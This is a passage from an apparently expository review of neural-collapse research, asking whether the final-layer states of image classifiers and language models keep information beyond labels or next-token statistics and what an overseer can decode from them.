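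The theorem concerns the best possible weights, which ordinary training may not find. But in the paper's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, trained networks collapsed more tightly as their depth increased from 2 to 34 blocks. A bigger limitation is that the main version of the theorem covers blocks with one linear layer, while the feed-forward part of a standard transformer block has two. For two-layer blocks, the proof requires weight decay that weakens with depth. Súkeník and colleagues give an example dataset on which these blocks can't reach collapse with constant weight decay. They also don't expect ordinary collapse in language pretraining, where the same context can have several correct continuations.

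### Does collapse extend to new photos?

All of this evidence comes from training images, but an overseer mostly cares about new ones. Researchers disagreed in 2021 and 2022 about whether collapse also occurs on new images, largely because they defined "collapse" differently.

Hui and colleagues distinguish two versions of collapse on new photos. Under strong test collapse, every new photo lands on the point of its true class, so its final state would repeat the correct label. Under weak test collapse, every new photo lands on one of the *K* points, but possibly the wrong one, so its final state would repeat the classifier's answer. For a husky that the classifier calls a wolf, only the weak version is possible. If the weak version held exactly, an overseer who had seen the classifier's answer would learn nothing more from the final state, because all photos given the same answer would have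 the same final state.

Strong test collapse can't be a general rule, because it would have to hold for training sets of any size. A network trained on ten photos would then classify all new ones as well as any classifier could. The weak version is possible in principle but didn't occur in experiments by Hui and colleagues. They trained networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 until the training loss was close to zero. The spread within classes never became negligible on the test images and was far larger than on the training images. They checked for both versions in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and neither occurred.

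Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. For two classes, they measure

*V* = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between their means)

and prove that, with high probability,

*V* on new images ≤ (*V* on training images + *B*)(1 + *A*)²

The terms *A* and *B* reflect how closely averages over the training images match averages over all images, and they typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images per class. In the experiments, *V* fell for both training and test images as training progressed.

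These results are compatible. If training has brought *V* down to 0 on the training images, with *A* = 0.1 and *B* = 0.05, the bound for new images is about 0.06. Longer training can't lower *V* on the training images further, but four times as many images per class would roughly halve the bound. Galanti and colleagues show that the spread on new images shrinks and should become small with enough data. Hui and colleagues find that it doesn't vanish as training continues on a fixed amount of data. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread on test images went down, which also fits the bound.

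Hui and colleagues tested the version of collapse that matters to an overseer, because a deployed classifier has a fixed training set. Its final states for new photos cluster by class but still differ within each cluster. The same is probably true of training images when a model sees each one at most once. Hui and colleagues point out that such models don't show collapse even on their training data, and that training on huge internet collections often works this way. The networks of 2020 were trained with hundreds of passes over a small collection, which especially favours collapse.

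Galanti and colleagues also found that photos from classes the network had never trained on formed clusters. These clusters got tighter as the number of training classes increased from 5 to 60, though on most datasets they stayed looser than those of the training classes. This is evidence against a simple reading of collapse, because a network can't be restating a label it was never trained on. If every final state sat exactly on one of the training classes' points, a new class couldn't form a cluster of its own. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, covers this line of work and a later bound by the same group.

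Hui and colleagues use an example to show how complete collapse would make final states less useful for other tasks. In the example, a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. If every final state is one of two points, a new classifier that reads those states can identify the original class of at most 20% of photos, because it has to guess among the five classes in each group. In a similar experiment with eight classes, networks that had collapsed more during two-group training did worse after retraining on the full task. But the retraining changed the whole network, so the drop in accuracy doesn't directly measure how much information the final states had lost.

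Papyan and colleagues originally argued that collapse improves accuracy on new images, but their own figures support this only weakly. Between the point of zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose by a median of about 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, it rose for VGG but fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet.

### How many layers back does it reach?

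In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that in some networks, an overseer would have to read a layer much earlier than the second-to-last to avoid collapsed features. They trained a linear probe to predict the class labels from each layer and found the first layer where its accuracy reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers after that one the tunnel.

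| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

The numbers under each image dataset are the layers where the tunnel begins. The tunnel takes up more than half of VGG-19 but only the last few layers of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel without changing where it started, while adding classes to the task shortened it.

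Inside the tunnel, the activations lose most of their dimensions. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this by counting the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that were at least a thousandth of the largest. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell to about ten, the number of classes. Photos of one class can still vary within ten dimensions, so this drop alone isn't neural collapse. In VGG-19, however, the classes also contracted towards their centres and moved apart on the way through the tunnel. The drop in dimensions happened within the first 75 training steps, long before the terminal phase, when neural collapse occurs.

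The tunnel discards information that other tasks could use. Masarczyk and colleagues probed networks trained on CIFAR-10 for ten classes from CIFAR-100, and accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell. This agrees with Galanti and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more classes kept more information useful for new ones. But the network still depends on the tunnel for its original task. Resetting the tunnel's layers to their initial weights badly damaged the network's accuracy, even though a probe placed before the tunnel could already predict most of the labels correctly.

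Hui and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of the same pattern, which they called cascading collapse. In a network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most completely, and the first collapsed least. They considered this result preliminary. A theorem by Súkeník and colleagues now supports part of it: in a deep enough network with the best possible weights, any fixed number of final layers, such as ten, will collapse. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed share of the layers, such as the last half, so there is still no proof that tunnels as long as the one in VGG-19 are optimal. The experiments on tunnel length also used small images and at most 100 classes, so the layer numbers in the table are a poor guide to where collapse begins in larger classifiers.

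## What do a classifier's last layers keep beyond the labels?

Researchers can check whether a classifier's final states keep more than the labels by training it on labels that leave out a known distinction, then looking for that distinction in the final states. For example, a network might learn to put airplanes and dogs in one class. If its final states collapsed completely, nothing in them would distinguish an airplane from a dog.

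### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. They merged its ten classes into five pairs (airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, deer with truck) and trained a ResNet-18 only on the five pair labels. Neural collapse occurred by the standard measures.

The team then computed the average squared distance between final states, both within each original class and between every pair of original classes. Airplanes stayed closer to other airplanes than to dogs, even long after the network had stopped making training errors. If only the labels mattered, an airplane would be as close to a typical dog as to a typical airplane.

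Early in training, the states formed ten clusters, one for each original class, although the network had received only five labels. They drew together into five clusters after training accuracy reached 100%. The merger remained incomplete even when Yang and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data.

To measure how much of the original classes survived, they tried to rebuild the ten labels from the final states:

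1. They flattened the training images' final states to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Within each of the five pairs, a standard clustering algorithm split the flattened points into two groups. It received no labels beyond the five.
3. They used the ten resulting groups as new labels and trained a linear probe to predict them from the full final states.
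4. They tested the probe on new photos with the ten true classes, using whichever match between groups and classes gave the best score.

The probe got more than 93% of the test photos right, about as many as the same architecture gets after training on all ten labels. If airplanes and dogs had shared a single final state, the clustering could not have separated them, and the probe would have scored about 50%.

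This result is compatible with the measured collapse. The usual measure leaves out every direction in which the class means don't differ, as the snow example showed. Five class means differ in at most four directions, so the contrast between airplanes and dogs could remain in the other 508 directions of a 512-number state without affecting the measure. It could also remain as a very small difference in the four directions that the measure covers, because a probe can give a small difference a large weight.

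### Which distinctions survive

The pairs in this experiment were arbitrary, and a dog looks nothing like an airplane. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five similar classes. This network's final states kept only some of the distinctions between classes within a group. In one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When the team assigned the same 100 classes to 20 groups at random, the classes within each group separated much more clearly.

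They also tried the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels with no visible difference between them. The final states first moved towards ten clusters rather than 20, and traces of the original ten remained at the end of training.

A small theoretical model shows how gradient descent can produce this kind of structure. Its inputs come from four well-separated clusters, with one label for the first two and another for the last two. Yang and colleagues prove that, after a certain number of training steps, a network with one hidden layer represents inputs from the same cluster much more similarly than inputs that share only a label. The proof doesn't cover unlimited training, so it is compatible with the theorems showing that the best possible weights give collapsed states.

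The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. Hui and colleagues found that VGG networks can still keep noticeable variation within classes. Such variation may therefore not be organised by anything an overseer would recognise.

### Retraining only the head

If a classifier has learned to use snow as a shortcut and labels a husky a wolf, its final state may still contain enough information about the animal to classify it correctly.

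In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed testing this with last-layer retraining. The method freezes every layer below the head and trains a new head on images in which the shortcut is less reliable. The final states don't change, so if the new head does well, the information it needs was already in them.

A common test is Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images show most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land. Researchers score classifiers by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. Average accuracy would hide a classifier's reliance on the background, because the background gives the right answer for most images.

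Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, applied the method to a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds. A new head reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% when they trained it on images with a different mix of birds and backgrounds, and 79.4% when they trained it on the original training images. The network's own head did worse than both. So although the network relied on backgrounds, its final states contained nearly everything needed to recognise the birds without them.

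### Why an earlier layer can do better

Uselis and Oh nevertheless argue against relying on the last layer. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on each layer of frozen networks, using nine datasets in which the test images differ from the training images. On Waterbirds, they compared the final layer (layer 8 in their count) with the one before it.

| Images used to train the new classifier | Layer 7 | Layer 8 (final state) |
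|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 86.7% | 79.4% |
| Images with a different mix of backgrounds | 94.0% | 93.9% |

In the bottom row, the bird is about as readable in the final state as in layer 7, which is consistent with the case for last-layer retraining. The top row is for classifiers trained on the original images, where background and bird usually agree, so a classifier can fit the images with either. There, a classifier on the final state relies on the background more than one on layer 7 does. Last-layer retraining tests whether the information about the bird is present, while training on the original images tests whether a classifier will use that information when the background also predicts the label.

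The gap was larger for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which blond men are one of the rare groups. With only the original training images, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% using the final state and 82.0% using the best earlier layer. Uselis and Oh chose that layer using images from the shifted distribution, so the method still needs some of those images.

In other cases, the final state did seem to have lost information. On a version of the MNIST digits in which colour is a misleading cue, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final state by 16.8 percentage points, even with plenty of shifted training images. Probes that could learn non-linear rules gave similar results, so the information hadn't just become unreadable to a linear classifier. The differences were much smaller for vision transformers, and on one dataset the final state was slightly ahead.

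Uselis and Oh looked for the cause by measuring distances between images of the same group, such as blond men:

sensitivity = |1 − (average distance from training to test images) / (average distance among training images)|

If the average squared distance is 4 between training images of blond men and 6 from test images to those training images, the sensitivity is 0.5. For rare groups in CelebA, sensitivity was much higher in the final state than in intermediate layers. New photos of blond men were further from the training photos than the training photos were from one another. The paper mentions one possible reason, which is that the network memorised the few examples it had.

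Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* that a pretrained model's final layer alone is rarely the best input for a new task, and they propose a method for combining several layers. Their claim fits the tunnel effect, in which the last layers discard information that the original task doesn't need.

### Ten thousand features in one final state

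In all of these tests, the researchers chose in advance which distinction to look for. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues instead trained a ResNet50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and learned a dictionary of directions from its final states. The dictionary has 10,000 directions, about five times as many as a final state has entries. Each final state is approximately a weighted sum of these directions, with no negative weights.

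To make sense of the features, the researchers grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30. Some clusters responded to colours such as those of sky or sea, and others to lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks or low-quality images. Many features related to people, although ImageNet has no dedicated class for humans. Others responded to parts of animals, such as ears, whiskers and insect legs.

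Few of these descriptions are class names, which is evidence against the idea that a classifier's last layer only restates the class labels. But a feature can closely follow a label without sharing its name. A whiskers feature, for example, could be active on nearly every photo of some cat class and on few others. Fel and colleagues didn't test how much each feature varies among photos with the same label, so we can't tell from the dictionary alone how many of its features are label-determined.

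Fel and colleagues also measured how easily a linear probe can read each feature from earlier layers. The network built features such as whiskers gradually over many layers. But colour features were available near the input, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carried them to the end with little change. A late layer can therefore contain information that the network computed much earlier and barely changed afterwards.

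They then calculated how much each feature adds to a class score, using the same arithmetic as in the husky example, and defined a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution. By the end of training, the features that took the most computation tended to have low importance, while simpler ones had higher importance. This pattern was not visible after the first pass through the data.

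A feature that adds the same amount to every logit can have high importance by this measure but no effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

### When the labels are wrong

The labels so far were all correct, though some were coarse, so a feature that tracked the label also tracked something real in the image. That need not be true when labels are wrong. If a photo of a cat is labelled "dog" and the network memorises that label, the final state might represent the assigned label, the actual animal or both.

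Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, tested where in a network memorisation happens. In their main experiment, they shuffled the labels of half the CIFAR-100 training images and trained a VGG-16 until it had memorised them. They then measured how easily linear boundaries could separate the classes at each layer. For the shuffled images, they did this twice, grouping them once by the labels used in training and once by their true classes.

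At the point in training when the network did best on new images, each layer already made the mislabeled images easier to separate by true class, even though the network was learning the wrong labels for them. The images were still about as hard to separate as the theory allows when grouped by those wrong labels.

By the end of training, the last few layers had changed abruptly. They now grouped the shuffled images by their wrong labels, and the true classes had become harder to separate again. The early layers had hardly changed. Stephenson and colleagues reset only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training, leaving the three linear layers after it unchanged, and the network recovered more than 90% of its best test accuracy.

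Their explanation for the order starts with the gradient at the head. For the row of class *k*, the part that depends on the labels is

−average over images of *P*(*k* | image)(*h* − *h̄*)

where *P*(*k* | image) is 1 if the image carries label *k* and 0 otherwise, and *h̄* is the average final state. Correctly labelled dogs tend to differ from the average in similar ways, so their terms add up. Randomly chosen images with the label "dog" differ from the average in unrelated ways, and their terms mostly cancel. The network therefore learns from the correct labels first and memorises the exceptions later.

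### Recovering the true classes

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much a memorising network still represents about the true classes of new images. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. Some random labels match the original by chance, so with ten classes, replacing 80% of them makes about 72% wrong. They trained each network until it reached near-perfect accuracy on these labels or had made 500 passes through the data.

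Their probe works on one layer at a time. For each class, it finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation among training images with that label. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions are closest in angle to the image's activations. The probe learns from the same noisy labels as the network, so it has no extra information about which ones are correct.

The table gives percent accuracy on new images with true labels, first for the network's own output and then for the probe on its best layer.

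| Network and dataset | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87 → 97 | 73 → 96 | 54 → 95 | 32 → 83 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 78 → 84 | 61 → 82 | 43 → 80 | 26 → 74 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67 → 67 | 52 → 62 | 34 → 58 | 20 → 44 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28 → 38 | 21 → 31 | 10 → 16 | 3 → 5 |

A short calculation makes the high scores less surprising. With ten equally large classes and 80% noise, 28% of the images labelled "3" are real threes, and each other digit makes up 8%. If an image's activations depend only on what it shows, the average for the label "3" is

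0.28*μ*₃ + 0.08(*μ*₀ + *μ*₁ + … ), with the sum over the nine other digits, = 0.2*μ*₃ + 0.8*μ*

where *μ*₃ is the average for real threes and *μ* the average for all digits. The second term is the same for every label, so the averages still differ from one another in the right directions. A probe that uses averages or main directions can therefore find the true classes without fitting any individual label. The network's own head has to fit them all.

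The calculation fails where the network has moved an image to match its wrong label, and how often this happened varied greatly between networks. At 40% noise, Ketha and Ramaswamy used the probe to relabel the training images. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, it gave the true class to 91% of the mislabelled images. In AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, it did so for only 0.4%, even though the same kind of probe was about 11 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet itself on new photos. Memorised labels seem to have largely determined AlexNet's states for its training images, but its states for new photos, which have no memorised labels, still carried some information about the true class.

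The best layer in the table often isn't the last one. In the fully connected network, later layers scored above 80% at the highest noise level, so the information reached the end of the network. In ResNet-18, the best layers were near the input. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tried three kinds of probe on the later layers of ResNet-18, and none was more accurate than the network itself.

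A control in the 2025 experiments weakens some of these results. At noise levels above 20%, a probe on an untrained network with random weights was more accurate than the trained network's own output. Probes on trained networks usually did better still, but for the fully connected MNIST network at 80% noise, the probe on the untrained network was more accurate. The 83% from the trained network's probe is therefore no evidence that training created features for digits.

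Another version of the experiment trained the probe on the true labels after the network had learned from noisy ones. This tests whether the network still holds information about the classes, not whether anyone could find the classes without the true labels. When all the noisy labels were random, the fully connected network's output was at chance, but a probe on its last hidden layer recognised 95% of new digits. In this version, probes on the best layer of every trained network beat those on an untrained network.

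### Putting the information to use

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) moved some of this hidden accuracy into the networks' outputs. The original probe compares squared quantities, which a linear head can't do, so they designed a simpler probe. It represents each class by one vector, the main direction of the activations that carry that label, and picks the class whose vector best matches the new image.

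Since a head also uses one vector per class, they could replace its rows with the probe's vectors and set the constants to zero. In most networks, this raised accuracy on new images with no further training and no correct labels beyond those already in the noisy set. ResNet-18 was again the main exception, and its accuracy fell at lower noise levels.

This is the clearest demonstration that information can be decodable from a final state without the network using it well. The old and new heads received the same final states, but the old head gave worse answers. When the team replaced the head partway through training and then continued training on the noisy labels, many of the networks lost part of the improvement.

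The choice of probe also affected the result. A standard logistic regression, trained to predict the noisy labels as accurately as possible, usually did worse than the new linear probe, especially at high noise. On some layers of the convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the single-vector probe found true classes that the earlier, more complicated probe had missed. A low score from one probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost the information.

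### Decodable, used and findable

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the property. In the Waterbirds experiment, the 93.9% measures how well a new head can use the final states, not how much the old head relied on the birds. An overseer who decoded "husky" from the final state of the wolf classifier could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier had based its answer on the animal rather than the snow.

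One can settle the question at the head with arithmetic, as Fel and colleagues did. Measuring effects through a final normalisation or earlier layers requires an experiment such as patching.

The experiments also depended on knowledge that an overseer may not have. Yang and colleagues knew that each of their labels covered two classes, so they knew how many clusters to ask for. They also had the true labels to name the clusters and check the result. Retraining a head on Waterbirds requires images in which the bird and background don't match, and someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on the background before collecting them. Uselis and Oh used shifted images to choose the layer, and Ketha and Ramaswamy used true test labels to identify the best one.

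With a learned dictionary, the overseer doesn't have to name a feature in advance, but must then find the relevant one among 10,000. Sorting the features by average importance helps find shortcuts that the classifier uses often. But if snow appears in only a few photos, its feature could rank low and still determine the classifier's answer for every husky photographed in winter.

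## Do a language model's final states hold more than next-token statistics?

A photo in a classifier's training set keeps the same label throughout training, but a phrase in a language model's training text can have several. For example, "She poured the tea into the" might come before "cup" in one story and "mug" in another. The model's final state might therefore encode the one token that came next in the training text, or the whole distribution of tokens that could come next. It might also hold facts that matter only later in the text, such as which character is lying.

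The output head of most language models discards almost no information from the final state, so whatever that state holds also affects the full list of logits. We don't yet know what information training puts there.

### Why most contexts have a single label

Short contexts often repeat in training data. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) note that over half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The training data therefore contain a real distribution over next tokens for this context.

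Nearly every long context in the training data occurs only once, so it has a single next token as its label. Even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10²⁰ possible contexts of 20 tokens, far more than the 4 × 10¹² or so tokens used to train OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out that neural collapse makes the success of language models puzzling. If a model perfectly fits a single next word for each context, neural collapse should put contexts followed by "vase" as far from those followed by "cup" as from those followed by "Tuesday". Yet after "Mary broke the", language models represent that the next word probably names something rigid, inanimate and medium-sized.

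### Measuring collapse in language models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories for up to ten passes through the data. They treated each of the 29,233 tokens in the stories as a class and measured how tightly the models' final states clustered by next token.

Language models were not expected to collapse fully. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the final state has dimensions, so the class means can't form a simplex. Some tokens are much more common than others, similar contexts precede different tokens, and training stops long before the loss reaches zero. Still, larger and longer-trained models scored as more collapsed on most of the measures, and also had lower loss on new stories.

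The measure of spread within classes makes this trend hard to interpret. For tokens *c* and *c*′, with variances σ² and mean states *μ*, it is

(σ²_c + σ²_c′) / (2‖*μ*_c − *μ*_c′‖⁴)

This measure divides by a fourth power, whereas the one Galanti and colleagues used for image classifiers divides by a square. Doubling every final state would leave their score unchanged, but here it multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, so the score falls to a quarter of its value without any collapse. Wu and Papyan found that class means get longer as models get wider and train for longer, so some of the apparent collapse may just come from that increase in length.

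To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, they trained 21 copies of one two-layer model, changing only the order of the training data. Spread within classes accounted for about 19% of the variation in validation loss, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). How often the head's prediction matched the nearest class mean accounted for 49%. The link between collapse and generalisation is therefore not entirely due to scale, but it is weak for spread within classes, the property that matters most here.

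Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that a fourth-power measure produced a false scaling trend in an earlier version of the work. The new version uses shares of the total variance, which don't depend on the length of the states. It covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and groups activations by the token that actually came next.

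In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance in activations was among contexts with the same next token. In GPT-2 XL, which had unusual geometry in other ways too, the share was 69%. The share would be zero if the next token in the text completely determined the state, as in collapse. No family showed a consistent trend with model size. The activations came from one layer before the last, so these percentages don't describe the final state exactly, but they are far from zero.

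### How much spread the output requires

Some of this spread is unavoidable. Suppose that, counting only "cup" and "mug", a model gives "cup" a 90% probability in half of its contexts and 10% in the other half. The difference between the two logits, (*w*_cup − *w*_mug) · *h*, must then be ln 9, about 2.2, in the first half and about −2.2 in the second. If *w*_cup − *w*_mug has length 1, the states must lie at least 2.2 from their mean, so their variance is at least 4.8.

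Abrahao proves a general bound for any two tokens:

variance of *h* ≥ 16*q̄*(1 − *q̄*)*I* / *R*²

Here *q̄* is the average probability of the first token, *R* is a limit on the length of the difference between the rows, and *I* is the information that the context gives about which of the two tokens to choose. In the example, *I* is about 0.37 nats and the bound is about 1.5, well below the true minimum of 4.8. The bound is still a conjecture for groups of more than two tokens.

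Abrahao also checked a slightly stronger form of the inequality, which uses only the variance of the difference between the two logits. It held for all 286 pairs of tokens tested in four models, with the median variance 21 times the minimum. The bound explains why final states can't depend only on a group of similar tokens when the context affects the choice within the group. But the model needs this variation just to output the right probabilities, so the bound doesn't show whether the states hold anything beyond the next-token distribution.

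### How shared next tokens pull contexts together

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* what final states should look like when contexts repeat and can be followed by several different tokens. They applied the unconstrained features model to distinct contexts instead of images. As the loss approaches its minimum, the directions of the states come to depend only on which tokens ever follow each context, not on how often each one does.

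They also give an approximation that you can work out by hand. In the table below, a 1 means the token follows the context somewhere in the training text.

| Context | cup | mug | title | game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She poured the tea into the | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| He drank from the | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They won the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The champion lifted the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting each row's average, ½, turns the first two rows into (½, ½, −½, −½), the third into (−½, −½, ½, ½) and the last into (½, −½, ½, −½). The cosine between two of these rows approximates the cosine between the final states. It is 1 for the tea and drinking contexts, −1 for tea and winning, and 0 for the champion context and each of the others. The champion context is midway between the others because it shares "cup" with two of them and "title" with the third.

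The tea and drinking contexts can have different next-word probabilities. If "cup" follows the first 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and "mug" follows otherwise, the difference between the logits for "cup" and "mug" must be 2.2 in the first context and 0 in the second. The difference between the two states stays fixed while the part they share keeps growing, so their directions converge even though their outputs stay different.

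When each context has only one next token, the same calculation gives ordinary neural collapse. The rows become (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) and its rearrangements, and any two different rows have a cosine of −1/3, the value for a four-class simplex.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses a singular value decomposition to split tables like this into independent patterns. In the example, the stronger pattern (singular value √3, about 1.7) contrasts "cup" and "mug" with "title" and "game". The weaker one (singular value 1) contrasts "cup" and "title" with "mug" and "game". In the paper's own small dataset of sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The paper shows that training learns stronger patterns first, though the derivation uses squared error rather than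 the usual cross-entropy loss.

These patterns come entirely from lists of next tokens, although they look like meaning. In this theory, two contexts with the same next-token distribution get the same final state, by the same averaging argument that proves collapse for class labels. The theory matched a four-layer transformer trained almost to the minimum possible loss on simplified stories with 104 distinct tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. It assumes that the final state has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but large models usually have many more tokens than dimensions.

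### A language of colours and shapes

*Structure Before Collapse* examines whether meaning can enter the final state when contexts with different labels have no next token in common. Its main experiment uses an artificial language with 800 examples, each made of three tokens: a unique ID number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model must predict one of eight labels, each a combination of colour and shape. For instance, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Nothing in the loss makes "red circle" closer to "red star" than to "blue star".

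The team compared the final states with two tables of expected similarities:

| Pair of examples | Shared attributes | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle and red star | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue star | 0 | 0 |

The "shared attributes" column describes states organised by meaning, and the "same label" column describes collapse. The team computed the inner product of the final states for every pair of examples and correlated these inner products with each table.

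In the largest model, with eight layers and a width of 64, the final states followed the meaning pattern after 30 passes through the data. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards the label pattern. For some models, the correlation with the meaning pattern peaked close to 1. Larger models showed both phases more strongly, so the early phase wasn't due to a lack of room in the final state.

Over all pairs, the two tables have a correlation of about 0.71, because examples with the same label also share both attributes. Even a fully collapsed model would therefore score about 0.71 for meaning. A better test, using only pairs with different labels, is whether a red circle is closer to a red star than to a blue star. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this difference rose early in training and then shrank.

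They explain the early phase with a simpler model, which adds up one learned vector for each input token and rescales the sum to length 1. In this version, each colour and shape has a single token. "Red" appears in 400 examples, so all 400 move its vector at once, while each ID's vector gets a push from only one example. If the model initially favours no label, the first training step moves a red-circle state approximately along

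201 × (row for "red circle") + 100 × (sum of the rows for the four labels that share its colour or shape)

The other three labels have zero weight. Red circles and red stars therefore start out moving in similar directions, even though their labels have nothing in common. But the loss keeps falling as each state lines up more closely with its own label's row, and the team proves that the alignment is exact at the minimum. Without the rescaling, some of the semantic structure remains at the end of training.

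The team repeated the transformer experiment with two more complex languages. In one, the classes of the subject and verb determined the class of the object. In the other, the nested structure of a sentence determined which earlier word mattered. The meaning pattern strengthened and then weakened in both. In the nested language, traces of it remained after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow models.

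Label structure was generally strongest in the layers nearest the output. In the colour-and-shape language, differences in meaning could remain visible in earlier and middle layers after the last layer had become more label-driven. In the other two languages, the upper layers often reflected both labels and meaning. The loss of a distinction in the final layer is therefore weak evidence that the whole network has lost it.

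### Do real models reach the collapsed phase?

In ordinary pretraining, language models probably don't memorise each context's next token, because they typically see most of their text only once or a few times. The models in *Structure Before Collapse* saw the same examples 10,000 times. A language model does better by giving similar contexts similar next-token distributions, since a context like "She poured the tea into the" may be followed by a different word, such as "mug", the next time. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when a model trains only on fresh text.

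Abrahao sorted tokens into ten groups by the average activations before each token, then measured the share of variance between groups as real models trained. In Pythia models, this share peaked at 15% to 21% within the first 512 training steps and fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. This resembles the early phase in the artificial languages. But the variation that replaced it was mostly among contexts with the same next token, whereas collapse would shrink the variation among such contexts.

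The share for groups then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six Pythia sizes. In OLMo 2 1B, it fell from 20% after about 1 billion tokens to 8% after 21 billion, rose to 12% after 1.3 trillion, and slipped to 11% by 4 trillion. It didn't recover in Pythia 1B, and Abrahao doesn't know why. None of these models was moving towards a final state that depends only on the next token.

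### Same next token, different future

A final state can reflect the whole next-token distribution and still leave out facts that matter only later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied such facts using artificial processes with known hidden states. In one process, the text repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can be in different situations that give the same next-token prediction:

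| Last two tokens | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 25% |

After "0, 1", the random bit must come next, and a 0 always follows it. After "1, 0", the reader can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Shai and colleagues call the reader's probabilities for the hidden states a *belief state*. An ideal predictor must distinguish these two belief states because they lead to different predictions one token later.

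They trained small transformers on two other processes and used linear regression to look for belief states in the activations. In one process, called Mess3, the belief states form a fractal, and the regression recovered it from the final layer. But different belief states in Mess3 also give different next-token predictions. The model has to distinguish them just to predict the next token, so finding them in the final layer doesn't show that the layer holds more than next-token statistics.

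The second process repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. The regression failed on the final layer and on every other single layer, but succeeded on all layers together. In that combined representation, distances between belief states had an *R*² of 0.95 with the true distances, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept information about the future, but a linear map could not read it from the final state.

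With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the output depends on just one direction of the state that the head reads, so the model could have stored the belief state in the other directions without changing its output. But the regression can only find linear structure, and Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task without representing the belief states linearly. The regression's failure to find the belief state in the final layer therefore doesn't prove that the information was gone.

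### Why the final state needs less

At each position, only the output head reads the final state. Later positions use attention to read from lower layers, so a fact needed 50 tokens later can stay in those layers and never reach the final state.

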